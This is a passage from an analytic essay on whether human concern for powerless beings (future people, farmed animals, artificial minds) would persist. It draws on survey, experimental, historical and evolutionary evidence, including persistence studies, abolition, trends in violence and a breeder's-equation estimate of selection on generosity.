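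Less extreme elites may differ from the public in other ways. Raymond Fisman and colleagues (2015) gave students at Yale Law School, many of whom would go on to powerful positions, a series of choices about dividing money with a stranger. Compared with a broad sample of Americans, the students gave less weight to the stranger's interests and cared much more about the total amount than about equal shares. This is not malice, but powerless beings could offer nothing to increase the total in return, so they would depend on the kind of concern that was weaker in these students.

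Power may also change the people who hold it. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) made some participants leaders in a game and let them choose how to divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders with more followers and more options were more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. Many of them had earlier said that a responsible leader would not do this. The experiment was brief and involved small sums, so it cannot show what decades of unchecked rule would do. But it suggests that choosing kind leaders would not be enough without limits on their power.

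If people with hostile aims were four times as common among those who controlled resources as in the general population, a ratio of kind to hostile spending of 40 to 1 among ordinary people would become about 10 to 1 among the powerful. The fourfold figure matches Babiak and colleagues' estimate for psychopathy, but psychopathy mostly means indifference to others' pain. Only a sadistic ruler would go on causing suffering after it had stopped being useful to him, and nobody has measured how common sadism is among the powerful.

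Althaus and Baumann suggest developing tests of malevolence that people cannot fake, perhaps using brain scans or other physical measurements, and screening candidates for the most powerful positions. This might keep out some dangerous people, but a ruler who controlled the tests could use them to exclude his opponents. Questionnaires would be of little use, because a clever manipulator can give the answers a kind person would. Experiments like the wallet ones are harder to cheat because participants do not know they are being tested, but a candidate for high office would suspect a test in any situation.

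## How far concern reaches beyond living humans

Most of the beings in Brauner and Grosse-Holz's thought experiment would be animals, artificial minds or people born long after us. People who show goodwill towards a stranger in a laboratory may not extend it to such beings.

Concern for people in the far future raises a different problem from concern for other kinds of beings. Someone born 10,000 years from now would be a contemporary of the agents in the thought experiment, and if present values carried over, those agents would treat her as people now treat one another. Our own concern for her matters mainly when we make decisions that later generations can't undo, such as using up a resource or locking in a constitution. An animal or an artificial mind, by contrast, would be unlike the people in power in whatever century it lived.

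### People who do not yet exist

Psychologists measure the moral circle with the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants place each of about 30 people, animals and things in the inner circle of their concern (3 points), the outer circle (2), the fringe (1) or outside the moral circle (0). Syropoulos, Law and Young gave the scale to 693 people online for *Caring for present and future generations alike* (2024). Family and other close people averaged 2.86, members of outgroups 1.57, animals and nature 1.56, and people living between 100 and 100,000 years from now 1.02.

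The researchers also asked whether participants agreed with statements about the importance of influencing the far future. They classed people as longtermists if they scored at least 75 out of 100 for the nearest period and no lower for later ones, and 154 people qualified.

| Years from now | Concern among longtermists | Concern among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.46 | 0.94 |
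| 10,000 | 1.33 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 1.35 | 0.59 |

Among everyone else, the score falls by 0.43 between 100 and 1,000 years, but by only 0.09 between 10,000 and 100,000 years. Discounting the future at a fixed annual rate would give a very different pattern. At 1 per cent a year, a harm 1,000 years away would count about a ten-thousandth as much as the same harm 100 years away (0.99^900 = 0.00012). The scores are only rough ranks, not exact amounts of concern, but they suggest that most people see everyone beyond the next few centuries as about equally remote and near the edge of what matters.

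Longtermists' concern is steadier partly because the researchers didn't count anyone as a longtermist if their agreement faded with distance. Participants could also agree with the statements without putting future welfare ahead of present welfare. In a later study of 1,166 people, the same team asked how strongly participants felt obliged to help future people even at some sacrifice today. On a scale of 0 to 100, longtermists averaged 78 for people 1,000 years away and 65 for people a million years away. Everyone else averaged 42 and 20.

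*Moral Future-Thinking* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) found a similar decline across five studies with 1,652 participants. The decline was steeper for humans than for animals and nature, and steeper for people socially close to the participants than for socially distant ones. The difference by social closeness makes sense, because a relative born in 1,000 years is practically a stranger, while a stranger born then is no less familiar than one alive now. *Intertemporal Empathy Decline* (Coleman and DeSteno, 2024) found in four experiments with 4,698 people that they also felt less empathy for someone's suffering if it lay in the future.

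Concern for future people also seems to be only weakly related to ordinary patience. In another study, Syropoulos and colleagues asked 770 people to choose repeatedly between a smaller sum now and a larger one up to 12 weeks later. After allowing for longtermist beliefs, people who chose the smaller sum more often cared only slightly less about future generations (a standardised coefficient of −0.09). This is a problem for Christiano's hope that selection for patience will favour people who care about the distant future, because someone can be patient about his own money without caring what happens to anyone in a thousand years.

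Concern for the future can change quickly. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024), in *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, showed some participants the first ten minutes of a lecture by MacAskill. In the first experiment, the lecture raised agreement with longtermism by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 67th percentile. In the second, it raised agreement by about half as much, and viewers promised somewhat more of a possible ten-dollar prize to a charity for the long-term future. The researchers measured these effects immediately, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. A different argument of the same length could presumably reduce concern for future people.

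### Leaving something for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues tested whether people would give up money for those who came after them. Five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If they took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for another group of five. If they took more, every later group got nothing. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another group. Players gained nothing by taking less, and later groups could not reward or punish them.

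About 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group survived the first, and no pool was left for a fourth group. A minority of greedy players had used up nearly all of them.

The researchers then had each group vote. Every player proposed an amount, and all five received the median proposal. All 20 pools now survived for as long as their games lasted. Suppose, for simplicity, that a cooperative player always asks for 10 units and a greedy one for 20. Without a vote, all five players must be cooperative for the pool to survive. With a vote, three are enough. If each player has a 68 per cent chance of being cooperative, the chance that the pool survives one group is

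- without a vote: 0.68^5 = 15 per cent
- with a vote: 0.68^5 + 5 × 0.68^4 × 0.32 + 10 × 0.68^3 × 0.32^2 = 81 per cent

Voting also raised the share of people who asked for no more than 10 units to 88 per cent, probably because nobody had to fear that others would take advantage of their restraint. At that rate, the chance of survival is nearly 99 per cent.

The vote had to bind all five players. When it bound only three, the other two often exhausted the pool. In simulations based on the players' decisions, 84 per cent of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, but only 1.5 per cent did when two players in each group could ignore it. An agreement among most of the world's powers to protect future people could fail in the same way if the rest stayed out.

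The sums were small, and the later generations were other participants, not people living centuries later. Majority rule also helps only if most people are at least moderately considerate. If each player had a 40 per cent chance of being cooperative, the pool would survive a vote only 32 per cent of the time. Voting would therefore help beings much less if only a minority cared enough about them to give something up.

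### Farmed animals

Farmed animals are the best available test of how people treat powerless beings whose suffering is useful to them. Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026) reports that people slaughtered about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, or nearly 11 for each person alive. The number rose by 1.85 per cent in a year, while the human population grew by 0.87 per cent. Fish farming is also growing and has produced more than wild fishing since 2013. The news site Green Queen reports an estimate that 74 per cent of farmed land animals live on factory farms, and that the share is 94 per cent for all farmed animals, including fish.

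World meat production reached 375 million tonnes in 2025. The OECD's forecast chapter *Meat* predicts that annual consumption per person will rise by about 0.7 kilograms to nearly 30 kilograms by 2035, less than half the previous decade's increase. It forecasts that ageing, prices, and concern about health, the environment and animal welfare will slow consumption growth in rich countries.

The number of farmed animals can keep rising even as growth in meat consumption slows. The OECD expects people to eat 20 per cent more poultry by 2035, partly because it is cheaper than beef. This would require roughly 15 billion more birds a year, even allowing for some increase in their size. A cow yields more than a hundred times as much meat as a chicken, so someone who replaces beef with chicken for the sake of the climate may cause many more animals to live on factory farms.

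People's stated views are much kinder than these figures suggest. In a 2017 Sentience Institute survey of 1,094 American adults, 49 per cent supported a ban on factory farming, 47 per cent a ban on slaughterhouses and 33 per cent a ban on all animal farming, according to Rethink Priorities' *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*. But Animal Charity Evaluators notes that 97 per cent of respondents to the same survey also called eating animals a personal choice that nobody had the right to make for them. Sentience Institute's *New poll shows majority uncomfortable with animal farming* (2017) puts vegetarians at under 10 per cent of the population.

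Many of those who supported closing slaughterhouses had probably not thought about what they would eat afterwards. Faunalytics' *Looking Closer At U.S. Attitudes Toward Factory Farming* describes a later survey of 700 people, in which 20 per cent supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Among those also asked to explain their reasoning, only 8 per cent supported one. In a larger survey of 2,698 people, support was nearly 16 per cent. The Sentience Institute had warned that earlier questions might have influenced later answers, and that it had phrased most of its statements in one direction.

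More modest proposals attract more support. Sentient Media reports a 2023 survey by an animal welfare charity in which 75 per cent of American adults favoured a ban on new factory farms. In 2018, about 63 per cent of Californian voters approved minimum space requirements for the hens, pigs and calves used to produce eggs and meat sold in the state. In 2022, about 63 per cent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to end factory farming over 25 years. The two electorates differ in many ways, but many people seem willing to pay somewhat more for eggs for the animals' sake, while far fewer seem willing to make a large change to what they eat.

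A person who votes for larger cages but buys the cheapest eggs may be acting consistently. Buying more expensive eggs on her own would change almost nothing, whereas a law would make everyone pay more and would change the lives of millions of hens. Players in Hauser and colleagues' game were likewise more willing to show restraint when a vote bound the others too. People's shopping therefore understates their concern for animals, though the votes show that this concern is still limited.

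Price also isn't the only obstacle to acting on concern for animals. Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk (2020) asked American consumers to choose between farmed beef, plant-based substitutes and meat grown from cells. At equal prices, 72 per cent of those who chose any product took the farmed beef. The choices were hypothetical, and the substitutes may improve, but the results suggest that most people's concern for cattle doesn't outweigh even a moderate preference for familiar food.

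All this counts against Brauner and Grosse-Holz's hope that slight concern would be enough to protect powerless beings. Most people seem to have some concern for farmed animals, but that concern has so far prevented only a small part of their suffering.

### Artificial minds

Technology and artificial intelligence had the lowest average score in Syropoulos and colleagues' study, 0.44 out of 3, which puts them mostly outside the moral circle. But participants who gave low scores may have done so simply because they thought machines have no feelings to care about.

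People give different answers when asked to assume that the machine can feel. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2025), by Anthis and colleagues at the Sentience Institute, reports surveys of American adults from 2021 and 2023. In 2023, 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI, and one in five believed some existing systems were already sentient. Eric Martínez and Christoph Winter (2021) asked 1,061 American adults to make a similar assumption. About a third would give sentient AI legal personhood in at least some cases, a smaller share than for any other group in the survey.

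In the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey, 69 per cent of respondents also supported a ban on developing sentient AI. Some may have wanted to prevent the suffering of artificial minds, while others may have feared what such minds would do to humans. Support for a ban is therefore weak evidence of how people would treat these minds if someone built them anyway.

Nobody has yet had to give up anything for a machine's welfare. If support for closing slaughterhouses can fall from 20 to 8 per cent when people have to explain themselves, support for the rights of artificial minds might fall just as far once those rights made a popular service more expensive. The surveys also treat as settled whether a particular system feels anything. In practice that is the hardest question, and the system's owner would often profit if people decided that it doesn't.

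Artificial minds may win sympathy more easily than chickens because they can talk. People find it easier to sympathise with someone who can describe her pain, and a system that many people regarded as a friend might win protection quickly. But developers could train a suffering system to say that it was content, or an unfeeling one to plead for its life. People would then sympathise with the most appealing machines, whether or not those machines suffered.

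### Whether the circle has expanded

Present indifference to animals and machines may be temporary if moral concern tends to widen over the long run, as the philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In his account, evolution first gave people concern for their relatives and for those who might return a favour. But people who live together have to justify their conduct to one another, and "because it benefits me" convinces nobody else. They therefore look for reasons that anyone could accept, and such reasons apply beyond the tribe. If pain is bad for me because of how it feels, it is hard to explain why it isn't bad for a foreigner or a pig.

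The abolition of legal slavery, the extension of the vote to women and the laws against cruelty to animals all fit this account. But many of the people who gained rights also fought for them. Slaves rebelled, workers went on strike, women organised, and colonised people made their countries too expensive to rule. Concessions to people with growing power are evidence of successful bargaining as much as of wider sympathy. Children and people with severe mental disabilities are better evidence for Singer, because they have gained substantial protection in many countries despite having little power of their own. Even so, they usually have relatives who can speak and vote on their behalf, and farmed chickens do not.

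The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the claim that moral concern has widened over history is based only on what has been added. Many earlier societies treated gods, spirits, sacred places and dead ancestors as having claims on the living, and modern societies have dropped nearly all of them. He also gives fetuses and prisoners as examples of narrowing. People call it moral progress when the circle widens, but when it narrows they say that whatever they have left out doesn't exist or doesn't count.

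One can answer that someone who stops making sacrifices to a river god has stopped believing in the god and is no less caring than before. This seems a good reply for gods, and perhaps for the dead, if they have no interests left to harm. It doesn't work for prisoners, since their existence isn't in doubt. The United States now locks up more than three times the share of its population that it did in the early 1970s, though many countries have also given up torture and execution as punishments. Whether abortion rights narrow the circle of concern depends on the moral status of the fetus, which people dispute.

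Gwern's examples suggest that a society can exclude a being from its concern without becoming less sympathetic, because it has come to believe there is nobody there to sympathise with. That belief was probably right about river gods, but future people could wrongly conclude the same about digital minds.

The circle can also widen in one direction while it narrows in another. *Moral circles*, an essay on the metaphor's complications, gives the example of a person who cares about all animals alive now but about few future beings. Governments can be inconsistent in much worse ways. Nazi Germany passed a comprehensive animal protection law in 1933 and stripped Jews of their citizenship two years later.

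Singer's claim therefore seems right about the legal standing of humans over the past two or three centuries, despite terrible reversals. There is much less support for a general rule that concern eventually extends to every being that can suffer. The number of animals in factory farms grew enormously while many countries were strengthening their laws against animal cruelty.

### Cheap concern and conflicting interests

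One reading of this evidence is that people extend their concern when doing so requires little sacrifice. In that case, a wealthy civilisation with good substitutes for meat and for suffering workers would probably protect nearly everyone. Another is that concern stops where it conflicts with the interests of those in power, in which case new wealth would also create new reasons to exploit the powerless.

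The international ban on commercial whaling fits the first reading. Kerosene and other products had replaced whale oil in most of its uses long before the ban took effect in 1986, so most countries gave up very little by agreeing to it. The laws on space for hens also fit, since they came mainly from places rich enough to pay more for eggs.

Meat consumption fits the second reading better. Suppose a family earns $30,000 a year and spends $600 on meat, and that treating the animals better would raise the price by half. The extra $300 would be 1 per cent of the family's income, or 0.5 per cent if its income doubled and it ate the same amount. Rising incomes should therefore have made it easier to treat animals well. But as countries grew richer, people mostly bought more meat, and producers met the demand with factory farms.

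A conflict of interest can also weaken the concern itself. Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian (2010) had about a hundred students eat either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who ate the beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals and gave a cow a lower moral status. The experiment was small, and its effects may not last, but it suggests that people adjust their moral views to suit what they already do. If so, surveys taken before anyone depends on artificial minds will overestimate how much people will later care about those minds.

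On both readings, even weak concern might be enough if good treatment cost nothing and nobody profited from the alternative, because people would then have no motive to deny that the victims matter. The readings differ on whether very rich people would pay to prevent suffering that was still slightly useful to them. The first implies that they would. The history of farming better supports the second, because people in rich countries could already afford to treat their animals much better than they do.

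## How long values have lasted and what has changed them

Experiments and surveys record what people want at one moment. The only direct evidence of whether those desires last comes from history, in which some attitudes have survived for centuries and others have changed within a lifetime.

### Hatred in the same towns

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and most towns with Jewish communities attacked them. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Voigtländer and Voth ask whether the same places were still unusually hostile to Jews almost 600 years later. They study 325 towns that had Jewish residents both in the fourteenth century and between the world wars. Of these, 235 carried out pogroms in 1348–50 and 90 did not.

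| | Towns with a medieval pogrom | Towns without one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of towns with violent attacks on Jews in the 1920s | 8.2% | 1.1% |
| Nazi share of the vote in May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Jews deported per 100 living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Share of synagogue towns with attacks on synagogues in 1938 | 93.8% | 79.1% |

Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and returned in larger numbers only in the seventeenth century. For generations, parents in many towns must have passed on hostility towards people their children had never met. Local customs may have helped them do so. Some churches displayed obscene carvings of Jews, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its pogrom of 1337 every year until 1968.

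The link between the two periods is weaker than it looks from the first row of the table. Only 20 towns had attacks in the 1920s, and 19 of them had also had a medieval pogrom. If two more towns without a medieval pogrom had seen an attack, the ratio of the two groups' attack rates would have fallen from about 7 to about 2.4. More than nine in ten towns with a medieval pogrom had no attack in the 1920s. The correlation between the medieval pogroms and the later attacks is 0.17, so the pogroms account for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the attacks (0.17² = 0.029).

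In some places the link broke. Voigtländer and Voth find essentially no connection between medieval and modern hatred in the cities of the Hanseatic League, an alliance of northern trading towns. It was also weaker in southern cities that were open to trade, and in cities that grew quickly after 1750, mostly through migration. Elsewhere few people moved. In Prussia before 1820, only about 2 per cent of people migrated in each generation. If newcomers replaced 2 per cent of a town's inhabitants every 25 years, the share of its ancestry that went back to 1350 would still have been

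0.98^19 = 0.68

or 68 per cent after 19 generations, in the 1820s. If they had replaced 10 per cent each time, it would have been 14 per cent. The hatred seems to have lasted partly because the families did, and few modern cities are so settled.

### The plough and the weather

A norm can also outlive the work that gave rise to it. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, test an old hypothesis that farming methods shaped gender roles. Ploughing takes a good deal of upper-body strength, so in societies that used ploughs, men did most of the field work and women worked more at home. Societies that farmed with hoes depended more on women's work in the fields. The descendants of plough users now have less equal views about men and women, and fewer of their women have jobs, run businesses or take part in politics.

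Perhaps societies that already favoured men were quicker to adopt the plough. To account for this, Alesina and colleagues compare places whose soil and climate suited different crops, since ploughs help much more with some crops than with others. They also study the children of immigrants to the United States, who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour market, and find that those whose ancestors used the plough hold less equal views of men and women. Hardly any of these people can ever have ploughed a field, so families must have passed on the norm without its original reason.

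Giuliano and Nunn (2020), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, try to explain why some societies keep their customs longer than others. When conditions stay the same, what worked for earlier generations will probably still work. Suppose that people who work things out for themselves find the best way to live 70 per cent of the time, while people who copy their parents find it unless conditions have changed. If conditions change in one generation out of ten, copying succeeds 90 per cent of the time and is the better policy. If they change in four out of ten, copying succeeds only 60 per cent of the time. Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. They report that people whose ancestors lived with a more variable climate now attach less importance to tradition.

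If Giuliano and Nunn are right, rapid technological change should weaken tradition, and values should last longer in a civilisation that has stopped inventing things. But Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared Giuliano and Nunn's article with the computer code behind it and found several major inconsistencies. Giuliano and Nunn published a correction that dealt with some of them. When Bertoli and colleagues changed the rest of the code to match the text, the relationship between climate and tradition became less clear-cut.

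### Whether the persistence is real

A more general criticism applies to all three studies. In *The standard errors of persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly pointed out that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in almost everything, so maps of two causally unrelated traits can match by accident. If wheat grows mainly in the north of a country and people in the north also happen to vote differently, 200 northern towns are not 200 separate pieces of evidence that wheat affects voting.

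Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, show how serious this can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns across a square and gave each town two unrelated characteristics that each varied gradually from place to place. They then tested for a link with a standard method that ignores location. It should have found a statistically significant link in about 5 per cent of trials, but it did so in 38 per cent.

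They then retested a main result from each of 30 well-known persistence studies, with better controls for location. Most of the original studies had reported p-values of about 0.001 or less, meaning that chance alone would produce a link that strong at most about once in a thousand times. Only two of the 30 retested results had p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value was 0.18 for the plough study and 0.07 for both the climate and pogrom studies.

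These results do not show that the whole literature is noise, even though chance alone would put one or two of the 30 studies below 0.05. Conley and Kelly's test usually divides the map into only four large regions, which makes a real effect hard to detect, and they stress that an effect may exist even where their test cannot confirm it. Also, if none of the effects were real, about half of the 30 p-values should be above 0.5, but only five are. Many of the effects may exist but be hard to measure, or journals may just have chosen to publish the most striking coincidences.

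Hans-Joachim Voth surveys the debate in *Persistence*. He questions whether the criticisms are valid and concludes that persistence is real, but admits that some researchers have credited the wrong historical cause or tried one analysis after another until something looked significant. Voth is hardly neutral, since he co-wrote the pogrom study, but that study partly answers Kelly. Voigtländer and Voth also compared towns that had a medieval pogrom with nearby towns that did not, typically about 20 miles away. The towns with a medieval pogrom were still about 8 percentage points more likely to have attacks in the 1920s. Towns so close together share most regional influences, and Conley and Kelly did not retest this comparison.

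Hostility can probably last for centuries where few people move, though its strength is very uncertain. It is harder to say how often attitudes last that long, because researchers look for persistence where they expect to find it and rarely write about medieval hatreds that disappeared. These studies also compare places, so they would not detect a trait that all humans share, such as sympathy for a crying child, however long it had lasted.

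### Values that changed within decades

*Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, used the World Values Survey to compare values in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. On average, the countries' values moved further apart, most of all on questions of tolerance and personal freedom, such as whether homosexuality or divorce is ever justifiable. The gap widened most between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, though countries within the same region became more alike.

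Countries' values can diverge even when they move in the same direction. If acceptance of divorce rises from 20 to 80 per cent in a rich country and from 15 to 30 per cent in a poorer one, the gap grows tenfold although both have become more tolerant. The poorer country might catch up later. But Jackson and Medvedev's results count against the idea that trade, travel and the internet are already merging the world's values into one. They also make the phrase "present human values" less definite, since the mix that carried over would depend on which countries had most influence at the time.

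A country's values can change without anyone changing their mind. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) studied 183 questions that the General Social Survey put to the same American adults three times, at two-year intervals. If someone really changed their view between the first and second interviews, their third answer should resemble the second more than the first. If they had a settled view but their answers varied a little from day to day, the first answer should predict the third as well as the second does. On most questions, the answers fitted the settled-view pattern better. Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young and on prominent public issues.

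Much social change must then come from new generations replacing old ones. Suppose 30 per cent of an older generation and 70 per cent of a younger one accept some practice, and nobody changes their mind. As the older generation shrinks from 80 to 20 per cent of the population, acceptance rises from 38 to 62 per cent. This kind of change would stop if people did not die, which is why MacAskill thinks immortality could make values permanent.

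Generational replacement cannot explain everything, though. Gallup found that 27 per cent of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71 per cent in 2023. New adults replace somewhat less than half of the adult population in 27 years, so they could account for a rise of 44 points only if nearly everyone who died had been opposed and nearly everyone who came of age was in favour. Millions of adults must have changed their minds. But their underlying disposition may have changed much less than their opinion. Many people learned during those years that a friend or relative was gay, and sympathy they already had may have led them to support same-sex marriage.

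### Was the end of slavery inevitable?

The abolition of slavery is the most important case of moral change for this question, because slavery existed in most large agricultural societies for thousands of years and is now illegal almost everywhere. If any society that grew rich and educated would have abolished it, there is some hope that moral progress does not depend on luck. But if abolition depended on a few people and events, present values may also be accidental, and later events could remove them.

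MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* that abolition was far from guaranteed. He draws on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who points out in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many people in Britain disliked slavery long before anyone organised against it. Quakers in Pennsylvania protested against it in 1688. In Brown's account, the crisis of the American Revolution turned this dislike into a movement, because each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty and the British wanted to recover their moral standing. Without the war, or without the small network of Quakers and evangelicals who founded the London abolition committee in 1787, the campaign might have started much later or not at all.

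The chief rival explanation for British abolition is economic. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery once the Caribbean plantations had lost their importance to its economy. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was profitable and still growing when Parliament banned it in 1807. Most historians now think Drescher was right about the profits. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimate that suppressing the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for 60 years. This is an important contrast with meat consumption, where concern has mostly given way to convenience. Slaves themselves also made the system harder to maintain, through the revolution that began in Haiti in 1791 and the Jamaican rebellion of 1831–32.

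The many countries that abolished slavery did not decide to do so independently. Britain used treaties, bribes and its navy to make other states give up the slave trade, and Brazil did so in 1850 only after British warships had entered its harbours. If one country's change of mind caused most of the others, there are only a few independent cases from which to judge whether abolition was inevitable. The best evidence that it was comes from cases that owed little to Britain. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, under an autocrat and with no mass movement, largely because defeat in the Crimean War had convinced its rulers that serfdom made the country weak.

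Abolition was also reversible. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it under Napoleon in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work in conditions close to slavery, and military defeat, not persuasion, ended the practice in Germany. Industrial wealth probably made some move away from slavery likely, but it did not determine when or how completely that would happen, and a world with modern technology and legal slavery is easy to imagine.

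### Whether people have become kinder

Most people believe that kindness is in decline. Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert, in *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), collected surveys from at least 60 countries and found this belief in all of them. Americans have held it since at least 1949. Yet people's answers about the present hardly changed from one decade to the next, for example when asked whether they had been treated with respect the day before or had recently helped a stranger. If morality had been declining for 70 years, those answers should have got steadily worse.

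Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that people hear mostly about bad behaviour in the present, while their bad memories fade faster than their good ones. One weakness in the evidence that kindness has been stable is that standards may have shifted along with behaviour. A remark that counted as respectful in 1965 might count as an insult today, so people's answers could stay the same even if behaviour had improved.

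Experiments avoid this problem because the choices stay the same. Mingliang Yuan and colleagues (2022) combined 511 American studies from 1956 to 2017, with more than 63,000 participants. In each study, people chose between an option best for themselves and one best for the group. Cooperation rose slightly over the period, although during much of that time Americans became less likely to say that most people can be trusted. The participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and students in 2017 were a much broader section of society than those in 1956. Still, the result makes a collapse of everyday goodwill very unlikely.

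The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over thousands of years. His evidence is strongest on murder. Court records suggest that between 20 and 40 people in every 100,000 were murdered each year in much of late medieval Europe, compared with about one today. He also argues that war killed a far larger share of people in societies without a state than in modern times. Critics such as the anthropologist Brian Ferguson reply that Pinker's list of prehistoric sites over-represents those where archaeologists found a massacre.

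The sharpest dispute is over the lack of war between great powers since 1945. Very large wars are rare and dominate the total number of deaths, so a few quiet decades prove little. Suppose that wars with more than 10 million deaths begin at random, once every 50 years on average. The chance of seeing none for 81 years is

e^(−81/50) = 0.20

or one in five, even if the risk has not changed at all. Aaron Clauset (2018) used a more careful model of the wars between states since 1823. He found that the present peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before one could statistically distinguish it from a lucky run. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), found no general decline in how readily states go to war or in how deadly wars become. This doesn't refute Pinker, since the risk may really have fallen, but nobody can show it from the number of wars alone.

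Even if Pinker is entirely right about the decline in violence, we would learn little from it about whether people have become kinder. He does not claim that human nature has improved, and he attributes much of the decline to states that punish violence and to trade that makes other people more valuable alive. A man who refrains from murder because he fears prison has not become kinder. If those institutions disappeared, the old level of violence might return within a generation. The decline would then be good evidence that institutions can reduce violence while people's mix of motives stays fairly constant, but much weaker evidence that the mix is changing.

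### Who has more children

Generous people currently seem to have more children than selfish people. This matters because kindness might decline if the reverse were true, however well parents taught it. *Generosity pays* (Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) found that people with more generous attitudes and behaviour had more children, using large surveys from the United States and Europe, some of which followed the same people for years. Generous people also tended to earn more than selfish people, and moderately generous people earned the most. Most people the researchers asked had expected the selfish to earn more.

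These are correlations, and a third factor may explain part of them. For example, someone who enjoys caring for others may both volunteer and want a large family. Selection would favor generosity whatever the reason generous people have more children, as long as their children tend to be generous too. But two or three generations in rich countries with modern contraception are a very small sample for judging whether the pattern will continue.

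Selection may also favour values that many people would not call progress. Tom Vogl and Jeremy Freese (2020) found that Americans from larger families are more conservative about abortion and same-sex marriage. Because larger families add more people to the next generation, differences in family size have made the country more conservative on these issues than it would otherwise have been. Yet support for same-sex marriage rose sharply during the same decades. In Price's equation, the selection term was negative for tolerance, but the transmission term was positive and far larger. Over decades, at least, what people learn from their peers can easily outweigh the effect of differences in fertility.

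### How fast selection could work

Genes change more slowly than opinions, and peers cannot change them by argument. To estimate how far genes influence a trait, researchers compare identical twins, who share practically all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If the correlation in generosity is 0.30 for identical twins and 0.15 for fraternal twins, doubling the difference gives a *heritability* of 0.3, meaning that genetic differences account for 30 per cent of the variation in generosity between people in that population. David Cesarini and colleagues (2009) had Swedish twins decide how much money to give away and estimated the heritability at about 20 per cent. Estimates from personality questionnaires are usually higher, at 30 to 50 per cent. The method assumes that parents and friends treat identical twins no more alike than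 fraternal ones. If that is wrong, the estimates are too high.

Animal breeders use heritability to predict how quickly a trait will respond to selection. Their equation is

R = h²S

Here h² is the heritability. S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average parent, counting each parent once for every child, and the average person. R is the resulting change in the next generation. If farmers breed only from cows that give 10 litres more milk than average, and the heritability is 0.3, the calves will grow up to give about 3 litres more than the previous generation. The other 7 litres came from luck, feeding and other things calves do not inherit.

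For generosity, take a heritability of 0.3 and a selection differential of 0.05 standard deviations. Then

R = 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015

standard deviations per generation, and the average moves by one standard deviation in about 67 generations, or roughly 1,700 years. With a heritability of 0.2 it would take 100 generations, and with 0.5 it would take 40. A selection differential of 0.05 is quite modest. If people have two children on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, a correlation of only 0.07 between generosity and number of children is enough to produce it (0.07 × 1.5 / 2 = 0.05).

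One standard deviation is a large change. If average generosity rose by that much, a person of average generosity today would be less generous than 84 per cent of the new population. Rare extremes would change even more. Suppose we call people cruel if they are in the top 1 per cent for callousness today. If average callousness fell by one standard deviation, only about 0.04 per cent of people would still reach that level, and if it rose by one, about 9 per cent would. Selection too weak for anyone to notice in a lifetime could therefore make cruel people about 25 times rarer, or 9 times more common, in less time than has passed since the Roman Empire.

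Such a forecast requires the same pressure to continue in one direction for 67 generations, which is very doubtful. The link between generosity and family size depends on contraception, housing costs, religion and much else that has changed since 1900. A pressure that reversed every few generations would mostly cancel itself out. Human sympathy has presumably survived many such reversals, perhaps partly because both very generous and very selfish people did worse than those in between.

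### From centuries to millions of years

Short-run rates from the breeder's equation also extrapolate poorly to very long periods. At 0.015 standard deviations per generation, generosity would move by 600 standard deviations in a million years, which is more than is possible for any human being. Long before then, selection would have used up the existing genetic variation, changed direction, or produced creatures to whom our scale of generosity didn't apply.

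Evidence that something has lasted has similar limits. If sympathy has survived through all of the roughly 12,000 generations of our species, we can rule out a high risk of losing it in any one generation, but not a low risk. At a risk of 1 in 4,000 per generation, sympathy would have had about a 5 per cent chance of surviving this long, so we cannot confidently rule out that risk. At the same risk, its chance of surviving another million years, or 40,000 generations, would be about 1 in 22,000.

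The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993) proposed a rule for cases in which we know only how long something has already lasted. If we happen to be observing it at a random point in its existence, the chance that it will last at least another T years, after t years so far, is

t / (t + T)

| What has lasted | Years so far | Chance of another million years |
|---|---|---|
| A trend in the World Values Survey | 40 | 0.004% |
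| Hostility to Jews in particular German towns | 600 | 0.06% |
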